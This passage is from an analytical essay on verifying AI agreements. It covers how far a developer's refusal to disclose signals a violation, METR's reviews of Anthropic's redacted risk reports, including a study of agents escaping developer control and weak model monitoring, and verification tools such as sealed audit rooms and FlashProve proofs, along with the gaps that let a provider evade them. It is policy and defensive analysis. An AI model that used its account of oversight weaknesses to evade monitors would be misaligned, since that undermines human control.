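*The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality* (Alferov, 2026) extended the period studied to the SEC's next rule change in 2021 and found that the increases in redaction and insider trading were smaller over this longer period. The 2021 change followed a Supreme Court decision that broadened the legal meaning of "confidential." Companies no longer have to show competitive harm. According to the law firm Troutman, they must state that the hidden information is immaterial and of a type they treat as private or confidential. Alferov found no increase in redactions after this second relaxation, and less insider trading around redactions.

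Results from China are less reassuring. Regulators there stopped requiring advance approval for redactions in 2016, and *To protect or to hide* reports that managers then began using redactions more to hide bad news. Redactions tracked bad news less closely where litigation risk was high, so fear of shareholder lawsuits may restrain American managers even without advance review. An AI agreement that let developers decide what to withhold would need a comparable restraint.

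### Disclosure games in the laboratory

Unlike investors, experimenters know exactly what each silent player is hiding. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2014) turned the costly disclosure model into a game in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*. Benndorf's thesis, *Privacy and Economics*, reports the full results. In Berlin, 204 people played 15 rounds in fixed groups of six. Each round, every player received a different productivity, from 200 to 607 points. Players who revealed their productivity earned that number minus a fee of 100, while those who concealed it earned the average productivity of all the concealing players in their group.

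The researchers rotated three sets of productivities. In theory, only the most productive player should reveal in market A, everyone except the least productive should in market B, and the top three should in market C, so half of all choices across the three should be to reveal. Players revealed 41 percent of the time when the instructions used neutral words, and 36 percent when the instructions called productivity a health status and described revealing it as buying a health certificate. The payoffs were identical, so the drop came from the wording. Staff who think of every training log as a trade secret might similarly refuse more often than the financial cost justifies.

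Players erred mostly by staying silent. With the health wording, they stayed silent 34 percent of the time when they should have revealed, and revealed 6 percent of the time when they should have stayed silent. With the neutral wording, the figures were 21 and 4 percent.

These results allow a direct test of how strongly silence indicates a violation. If the least productive player in each group counts as the violator, the prior is one in six, or 17 percent. The published revelation rates then give the following posteriors.

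| Market | Posterior after silence, in theory | Actual, neutral wording | Actual, health wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| C | 33% | 29% | 25% |
| B | 100% | 44% | 32% |

The theory predicts well when silence should be only weak evidence of bad news, but fails when silence should be proof of it. In market B, a verifier who relied on the theory would be certain that every silent party was guilty, and would be wrong more than half the time.

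The second-lowest player in market B, with a productivity of 448, shows why. If everyone above them reveals, this player earns 348 by revealing and 324 by staying silent alongside the player at 200. Working this out takes five steps of reasoning about what the others will do, and only about a third of players in this position revealed. But if the player at 510 also stayed silent, as happened in more than half of rounds with the health wording, the player at 448 could earn 386 by staying silent, rather than 348 by revealing. When a few developers refuse without good reason, refusing becomes more attractive to others.

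Players improved with practice, and by the end more than 90 percent of choices in the neutral version matched the theory. Telling players what everyone else in their group had chosen made almost no difference. Developers, however, may answer only a handful of requests for their most sensitive records, which would give them little practice.

In a follow-up, the researchers cut the fee to almost nothing and had other participants play employers, who bid for the workers. Disclosure rose sharply, as the theory predicts, but the least productive workers still disclosed too little. According to Benndorf, this was partly because employers bid less competitively for workers who had disclosed. A verifier could create a similar problem by responding to full disclosure with repeated new demands.

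Secrecy costs also varied widely in an experiment that offered people money for their personal data. About five in six sold their contact details, some for as little as €5. About one in six persistently refused, turning down as much as €50 in one version. Companies are not individuals, but a similar split among them, with a few very reluctant to disclose and many relaxed about it, would fit the fatter-tailed distribution of secrecy costs.

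### A verifier that is too trusting or too suspicious

People can also misjudge what silence means. In the number-guessing experiment by Jin and colleagues, players guessed too high when their partner did not report a number. The partners, who wanted high guesses, predicted these guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on their predictions. For example, if players guess 2.4 when no number is reported, a partner does better by withholding a 1 or a 2. If those two numbers are equally likely, the withheld number averages 1.5, far below the guess.

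A verifier makes a similar error if it misjudges how often compliant developers refuse. In the base case, 37 percent of them do, and a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 10 to 23 percent. A verifier that believes only 5 percent of compliant developers refuse would put that probability at 69 percent after a refusal. Under a "more likely than not" standard, it would find all 431 refusing developers in violation, 331 of them wrongly.

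A trusting verifier that believes 80 percent of compliant developers refuse would estimate a 12 percent chance that a developer that refuses is in violation. The $10 million investigation considered earlier is worthwhile only above about 17 percent, so the verifier would not investigate. Investigating all 431 developers would have cost $4.31 billion and caught 100 violators, which is worth $6 billion to the parties. The verifier therefore gives up $1.69 billion by trusting the refusals.

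Counting refusals could expose both errors. Among 1,000 developers, the suspicious verifier should expect 145 refusals and the trusting one 820, but each would receive 431. Among a dozen developers, the three figures are about 2, 10 and 5, so the count might expose a large error even in a small industry. But a verifier who receives more refusals than expected can't tell from the count alone whether it underestimated how many compliant developers refuse or how many developers are violators.

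A lenient policy can be self-fulfilling, just as a harsh one can. Suppose developers learn that the verifier rarely acts on a refusal, so the expected penalty for refusing falls from $1 billion to $500 million. If secrecy costs are exponentially distributed, 61 percent of compliant developers then refuse, and the actual probability that a refusing developer is noncompliant falls to about 15 percent. Investigating refusals is no longer worth the cost, so the lenient policy looks correct. Refusals would become worth investigating again only if the verifier first restored the larger penalty.

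### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The studies of filings detect average differences across many companies, so they are of limited use for judging one refusal. A verifier may oversee only a dozen frontier developers. If four refuse one year and five the next, one company's decision has raised refusals by 25 percent, slightly more than redactions rose after 2019.

Investors can also tolerate errors that a verifier can't. Someone who holds shares in 100 redacting companies can do well enough by pricing them correctly on average, because overpaying for some is offset by underpaying for others. But a verifier can't offset sanctioning an innocent developer by letting a guilty one go.

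A redaction also hides much less than a refusal. Investors can read the rest of the contract, and before 2019 the SEC saw the redacted text too. A developer that refuses to hand over its logs may show them to nobody. Companies had mixed motives for redacting even when a regulator read the full text, so a verifier that sees nothing should be at least as cautious about accepting a developer's stated reason for refusing.

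Bad news is common in business, but serious violations of an AI agreement might be rare, which would make silence weaker evidence of a violation than of bad news. Suppose those with something to hide stay silent twice as often as others. If half of all companies have bad news, the probability that a silent company has it is 67 percent. If only 5 percent of developers are violators, the probability that a silent developer is one is less than 10 percent. Violators facing heavy sanctions may refuse to disclose more consistently than managers hiding a bad quarter, which would raise the probability for developers.

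Finally, researchers can compare a company's redactions with the earnings it later reports. A hidden training run may leave no such public trace, so a verifier might never learn whether it had interpreted a refusal correctly. A time limit like the SEC's ten-year limit on confidentiality could partly solve this. If a developer's right to withhold its logs expired after a few years, the verifier could inspect them and count how many past refusals had been innocent, provided the developer had been required to keep the logs intact.

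## What AI developers have withheld from outside reviewers

Investors never see the redacted passages in company filings, so studies of those filings can only estimate what the passages contain. A few outside reviewers of AI developers, however, have read the hidden material. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests frontier models and examines developers' safety claims about them. Developers show it internal records that they keep from the public. METR publishes its conclusions and often states whether they depend on material the developer redacted.

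### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

In the second half of 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. The material Anthropic provided included metrics on different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for its analysis.

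Most of the team concluded that on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, also with substantial uncertainty.

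The main public evidence is a composite score that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

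METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the evidence it could not discuss consists of key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found it hard even to describe some of these redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

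Anthropic's reason is believable. A rival that knew how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and where its research was getting stuck, could better decide where to spend its money. But a regulator would want the same facts to judge whether progress will accelerate further. According to Mowshowitz's summary, one of METR's central conclusions is that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but the public doesn't have the analysis of bottlenecks behind that conclusion.

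Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true for the causes of the acceleration and for what comes next. But the redacted evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed the estimate of the rate much, because METR's final range of about 1.3 to 3 is nearly as wide as the range from the public scores. This comparison is rough because the two ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

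It is also unclear whether Anthropic had bad news to hide. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress might please investors even though it would worry a safety regulator. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

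### Two versions of a risk report

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had already written in a public report on its models' risks in August 2026 that AI assistance made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa recounts that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

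The published wording was consistent with the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two. If the true figure were normally distributed around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that it exceeded two would be 46 percent. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance, perhaps to a third. A reader of the public version could reasonably have assumed the chance was much smaller.

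A more skeptical reader could have used Grossman's reasoning about the boxes of apples to get close to the private figure. A company whose research was only 1.3 times as fast would have had reason to say "less than one and a half," so "less than two" suggests a figure near two. Few people seem to have read it that way. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They may have formed these views before August or had a different measure in mind. Still, the pattern resembles the experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which players inferred too little from what others left out.

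How close Anthropic was to a doubling mattered because its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The private version thus changed METR's view of how much margin was left more than its view of the immediate danger. A verifier checking a compute limit could face the same problem, since a run at 20 percent of the limit and one at 98 percent are both "below the limit."

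After the November assessment, McCandlish wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That difficulty is a partial defense of the August wording, because a precise figure could have misled readers, but it is also a reason to publish a range.

### Redactions that changed little

METR's earlier reviews describe more modest secrets. In October 2025, it examined Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without its planned redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any were material to its disagreements with Anthropic.

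According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the redactions in Anthropic's report were small. They covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how its models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the hidden passages fitted these descriptions and judged the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had marked each redaction in place, so readers could tell which parts of the argument were complete.

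Two pieces of redacted information did affect METR's assessment, and both supported Anthropic. One was an estimate of how much more effective computing power (adjusted for better methods) Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4, which helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability over an earlier model. The other described the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and helped METR agree that the low-risk finding applied to both. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic noted in the public version that it had shared this information. An important redaction can therefore hide evidence in the developer's favor, as happens when a compliant developer refuses to open its logs.

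In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR withheld details of a checklist of assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of this affected the conclusions.

In a larger exercise in February and March 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. According to METR's posts, collected in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, apart from redactions noted in the text, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

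Statements about redactions cover only what a developer wrote down and then removed. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw five passages missing from the public version. Two months later, it reviewed another risk report on the same model. That report contained no redactions, but according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarized. METR did not consider whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

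METR discovered that Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a negative one in the summary of the survey. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. A count of redactions would have made this report look more open than the one with five passages missing. A reviewer should therefore also say whether its own conclusions depend on evidence that the developer didn't include.

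### What the reviewer's statement is worth

The terms of the November assessment allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This right is valuable because Anthropic cannot control what METR says about the importance of the redactions. Without such a statement, readers have to treat all redactions alike.

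In a hypothetical set of 100 reviews with redactions, the hidden evidence is less reassuring than the published text in 20. The reviewer reports an important redaction in 16 of those 20, and also in 16 of the other 80 because the evidence hidden in those 16 is important but harmless. Before reading the reviewer's statement, the public should put the chance of hidden bad news at 20 percent. That chance rises to 50 percent if the reviewer says that something important is missing, and falls to 6 percent if the reviewer says that nothing important is missing.

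A reviewer may also hesitate to criticize a company that it depends on for access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also discloses that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR says a colleague without this conflict checked that person's work. The table shows what happens if a reluctant reviewer reports only half of the important redactions, regardless of what those redactions hide.

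| | Reviews reporting an important redaction | Share of these hiding bad news | Reviews reporting none | Share of these hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reviewer | 32 | 50% | 68 | 6% |
| Reluctant reviewer | 16 | 50% | 84 | 14% |

A warning from a reviewer who is reluctant to report problems is as informative as one from a candid reviewer, but a reassurance from the reluctant reviewer is much less informative. Readers can therefore take METR's November warning at close to face value even if they worry about METR's independence, but they have more reason to be cautious about the reviews in which it reported nothing important.

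A statement that hidden material was "important" would be more useful if it also said whether the material strengthened or weakened the developer's case, because readers otherwise can't tell whether to be more or less worried. In October 2025, the important hidden material made Anthropic's case stronger. A year later, hidden material weakened it on one point. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described how examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

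Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or vetoed its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The power to veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group. If three of ten reviews are critical and the company blocks two of the critical ones, the public sees eight reviews, only one of them critical.

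Newer terms remove this problem for some reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the team's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay protects a secret while it is most valuable, but any warning in the report may then arrive after the company has moved on to a more capable model.

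Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on evaluators' opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In financial auditing, outsiders know roughly what an auditor has checked. When METR reports that hidden evidence supports its conclusion, another competent reviewer might disagree after seeing the same evidence, as some of METR's own team did in November. Giving several reviewers the same hidden files would show how much the conclusion depends on who reads them. OpenAI's four assessors may not provide this test, because each works within its own agreed scope.

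Checking whether a run exceeded a compute limit requires less judgment than predicting whether AI research will accelerate. Two inspectors with the same complete logs should calculate nearly the same compute total. So if a verifier states that redacted logs support its finding, that could deserve more trust than a similar statement about a risk assessment.

### When a developer refuses the reviewer

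In the dispute over the undeclared training run, the developer would keep its logs from the verifier as well as from the public. The reviews contain little evidence about refusals of that kind, partly because developers take part voluntarily. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and more capable models, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

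The dropped check resembles a refusal more closely than any of the redactions do. It is still weak evidence of bad news, because computing figures are sensitive for every developer, and Anthropic lists them among the information it can't share publicly. Yet METR had already seen other computing data in confidence, so sensitivity doesn't fully explain why Anthropic dropped this check. METR was at least able to report that the check was dropped. An inspection agreement could require such reports, so that the parties would know which requests a developer had turned down as well as what the inspectors found.

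These cases cannot show how often compliant developers in general would refuse. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of company risk reports, and all five concern Anthropic. A developer with more to hide, or with more valuable secrets, could avoid such a review by never inviting METR to do one.

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeats that the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

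Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered the same day. He recognized the case for not publishing the material, but argued that the company could still share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

His offer removes much of the stated reason for refusing. If a confidential copy had a 10 percent chance of leaking, the expected loss would be a tenth of the loss from publication. Fear of competitors would therefore explain a second refusal less well than the first. Outsiders would still learn little about the pace of research from a second refusal, because METR has seen the hidden evidence and Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

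Anthropic could still reasonably fear setting a precedent. If ten legislatures each received a copy of the report, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 65 percent. Attackers also target specialist reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A committee could address this concern by offering to read the report on Anthropic's premises without taking a copy.

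## Making disclosure cheap enough that refusal is informative

A verifier can make refusals more informative by making disclosure safer. Suppose the mean secrecy cost of $1 billion in the base case comes from a 10 percent chance of leaking secrets worth $10 billion on average. If the verifier offers a channel with only a 2 percent chance of a leak, the mean cost falls to $200 million, and the share of innocent developers that refuse falls from 37 percent to 0.7 percent. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation from 10 percent to 94 percent, compared with 23 percent in the base case.

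| Chance of a leak | Mean secrecy cost | Innocent refusals among 900 compliant developers | Posterior after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | 331 | 23% |
| 5% | $500 million | 122 | 45% |
| 3% | $300 million | 32 | 76% |
| 2% | $200 million | 6 | 94% |

Halving the chance of a leak does not lower it enough to meet even a "more likely than not" standard, which requires a chance below about 4.5 percent. A 90 percent standard requires a chance below about 2.3 percent. With the fatter tail of costs described earlier, the 94 percent figure falls to 80 percent.

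Violators refuse either way, so the offer only changes how many compliant developers refuse. The verifier therefore treats a refusal as stronger evidence of a violation, even if nobody has broken a rule. Suppose all 1,000 developers comply, but the verifier starts with a 10 percent probability that each is a violator. About 368 of them would refuse the old request, but only seven would refuse the new one. The other 361 clear themselves, while the seven look much guiltier than before. The verifier puts the probability of a violation at 94 percent for each of them, although all seven comply.

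The low number of refusals should make the verifier somewhat less suspicious of these seven. If there were 100 violators, it would have expected about 106 refusals, so receiving only seven suggests that violations are much rarer than it assumed. The count is less helpful when there are only a dozen developers, because there is a one in four chance that nobody refuses even if the 10 percent prior is right.

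### Asking for less

The verifier can also reduce the cost of a leak. In the earlier example, narrowing the request to the facts needed for a compute check cut the expected loss to $50 million, even with a 10 percent chance of a leak. This is a quarter of the expected loss from sending the full $10 billion of secrets through the safer channel.

A summary that the developer writes after a dispute has begun proves little, however. The developer can make its records more credible by publishing a hash of each log entry on the day it makes the entry. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals practically nothing about the contents but changes completely if anyone alters them, so the developer can't rewrite the log later without detection. A Merkle tree combines thousands of these hashes into one, so that the developer can reveal a single entry and prove that it belongs to the log without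 showing the rest.

The verifier can then choose entries at random and compare them with other evidence, such as power readings. If 300 entries all prove accurate, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the log's entries are false. This check takes few resources and exposes only those 300 entries, but it can't reveal a run that the developer never logged.

### Letting an inspector look

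An outside inspector can read the complete records and report only a conclusion to the verifier, much as METR's embedded reviewers do. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk that an inspector reveals secrets or takes them to another job. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers protects the weights but not the training methods. Rival states may also struggle to agree on an inspector.

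It helps if inspections are routine. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, note that inspectors regularly visit declared sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no state has ever invoked the treaty's procedure for challenging another state. A challenge is an accusation, which makes it risky to issue. If every large developer opens its logs to an inspector each quarter, asking to see them isn't an accusation, and the verifier can learn who refuses without waiting for a crisis.

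### A sealed audit computer

A computer kept on the developer's site can replace the inspector. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes such a system for agreements between rival states. The system is meant to fit existing data centers, and Cankaya invites specialists to point out mistakes in the draft.

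In this design, data leaves the data center as light in a glass fiber, and a splitter sends a copy to the verifier's computer. That computer hashes the traffic and passes on only the hash, which the developer can check before it leaves the building. Later the verifier selects some of these hashes. For each one, the developer brings the original input, code and model weights to a sealed room inside the data center, where the verifier's audit computer runs the model on that input again. If the new output has the same hash as the old one, the developer did run that model on that input. Only a signed verdict leaves the room. The splitter is a piece of glass with no electronics, so neither side has to trust a chip from the other.

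The audit computer might still leak information, for example through the timing of its messages. If the room's shielding limited such leaks to 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 20-kilobyte training recipe would take less than three minutes. A sealed room therefore protects weights much better than methods. The developer could instead rerun the calculation on its own computer and show the verifier only hashes, but then the verifier couldn't read the program to see whether it was training a model or only running one.

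According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic already limits upload speeds so that stealing a model's weights would take a long time. They add that output to customers remains an open channel, because inference servers now produce around a terabyte of text a day and a provider can't easily restrict it.

Recomputation also requires that repeating a calculation give the same result, which often doesn't happen with language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even when set to choose the most likely token every time. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the results depend on details such as the order in which a chip adds numbers. One changed token changes everything after it, so an honest developer could fail an audit.

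One remedy is to fix the order of the calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 chips. Another is to tolerate small differences. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, compared the raw scores that small open models assign to possible next tokens. Repeated runs of the same model differed by at most 11 on their scale, while one extra training step changed the scores by at least 471. Their method requires public weights, but an audit computer in a sealed room would have the weights anyway.

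Sealed rooms suit inference better than training. A few chips can reproduce a single reply because it depends on a fixed model and a short input, but a step of a large training run depends on the model's full state at that moment and on traffic between thousands of chips.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a chip, designed so that even the machine's owner can't see inside it. The chip hashes the software running there and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The developer and the verifier could agree on a program that adds up the computation recorded in a log, and the developer could run it on the full log inside the isolated area. The verifier would receive the attestation and an answer such as "below the limit". The developer must have published hashes of the log beforehand,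 because otherwise it could run the program on a false log.

Many data centers need no new hardware for this. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have the required features. But both sides must trust the chip's maker. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists risks including theft of the manufacturer's keys, faulty firmware, and side channels, such as power use, that reveal what the chip is doing. Song adds that the approach doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

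noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious gap in an arms-control setting, since the developer under suspicion has the chip in its own building and may have a government's laboratories behind it. A Chinese developer would also have to trust an American manufacturer with its secrets. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

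### How FlashProve works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. It relies on mathematics, so the verifier doesn't need to trust an inspector or a chip maker. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. Pal and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the best of them took thousands of times as long as ordinary inference.

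In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026), Anthropic announced FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It lets a provider prove that a reply came from a particular set of weights.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, the provider needs a new one.

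After the model replies, the provider repeats the calculation in whole numbers and records the intermediate results. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that any false value affects a large share of the encoded record. It then commits to the encoded record with a Merkle tree. The resulting hash determines which positions the provider must open, so the provider can't choose convenient ones. If a false value changed half of the positions, 40 random checks would miss it about once in a trillion attempts. Added random values keep the opened positions from revealing anything about the weights.

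Anyone with the commitment, request, reply and proof can then check them without the weights or a graphics chip. The check takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100 chip proved 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each in under four minutes, or about 110 tokens a second. Each proof was about 19 megabytes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when it works in batches. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, proved 86 tokens a minute for Gemma 3,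 a smaller model.

The proof still takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so no provider would want to prove every reply. A provider can instead record its replies and prove only those that a verifier then picks at random. Suppose a provider sends ten million replies a day and must prove 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000. At 72 times the normal GPU time, that adds less than 1 percent to its computing bill. If it used an unapproved model for 1 percent of replies, and no such reply could pass, its chance of escaping detection for a day would be about one in 23,000. Sampling also makes the commitment last more than 40 years, compared with less than two days if every reply were proved.

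### What a valid proof leaves out

FlashProve currently handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too few for long documents or for agents that work for hours. Solberg points out that by default FlashProve checks only one token, the model's most likely next word after the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but applies a looser rule. Neither setting checks how the provider chose among likely tokens, and a reply the provider cut short passes as complete.

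The whole-number version of the model also differs slightly from the model that providers serve. In Anthropic's tests, its most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model might fail single-token checks about that often. If the prior probability that the provider is cheating is 10 percent, one failed check would raise it to at most 62 percent at the first rate and 54 percent at the second. Unlike repeated refusals, repeated failures add evidence, because an honest provider should fail only at the known rate.

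Song considers this mismatch a more fundamental problem than speed. A provider that can't produce a proof looks exactly like one that refuses to. Failures can also leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden values inside the model. To avoid these problems, Song's system checks random samples of the calculation the provider actually ran and allows for normal rounding errors. The target is for an honest provider to fail less than once in a million replies.

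This flexibility weakens the guarantee. By default, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent means a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. Song's tests of complete proofs also used much smaller models than Anthropic's, and there is still no finished argument that the fastest version reveals nothing.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choice of tokens, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. It takes 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary inference and costs about 6.4 cents in computing for 4,096 tokens. But Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 days at 1,000 proofs a day. Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

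Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress". Its central guarantees have machine-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match exactly. A verifier that wanted to punish a developer over a failed proof would first need independent experts to compare all three.

### Proving how a model was trained

None of these inference proofs would settle the dispute over the undeclared training run, because they show which model answered, not how much computation went into training it. A model trained with ten times the permitted computation can still produce a valid proof. The proofs are more useful for safety tests. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes how an auditor could confirm that a running model is the one outsiders evaluated.

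Inference proofs could also help indirectly, by showing that chips were busy with permitted work. Razzaq lists this among the uses Anthropic proposes to support rules on the pace of AI development. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips and the verifier can account for 95 percent of their time. The remaining time is equivalent to 1,000 chips running full-time, which would take nearly five years to complete the run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations described earlier. But a proof doesn't show which chips did the work. Song's system, for example, proves only that the provider has a valid record of the calculation. The verifier would still need power meters or network taps to connect the replies to the chips at that site.

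Proving how a model was trained is much harder, because a training run is a long chain of steps across thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this figure reflects existing methods, which prove every calculation in a form that chips don't normally use. They propose checking randomly chosen steps of the calculation the chips actually performed.

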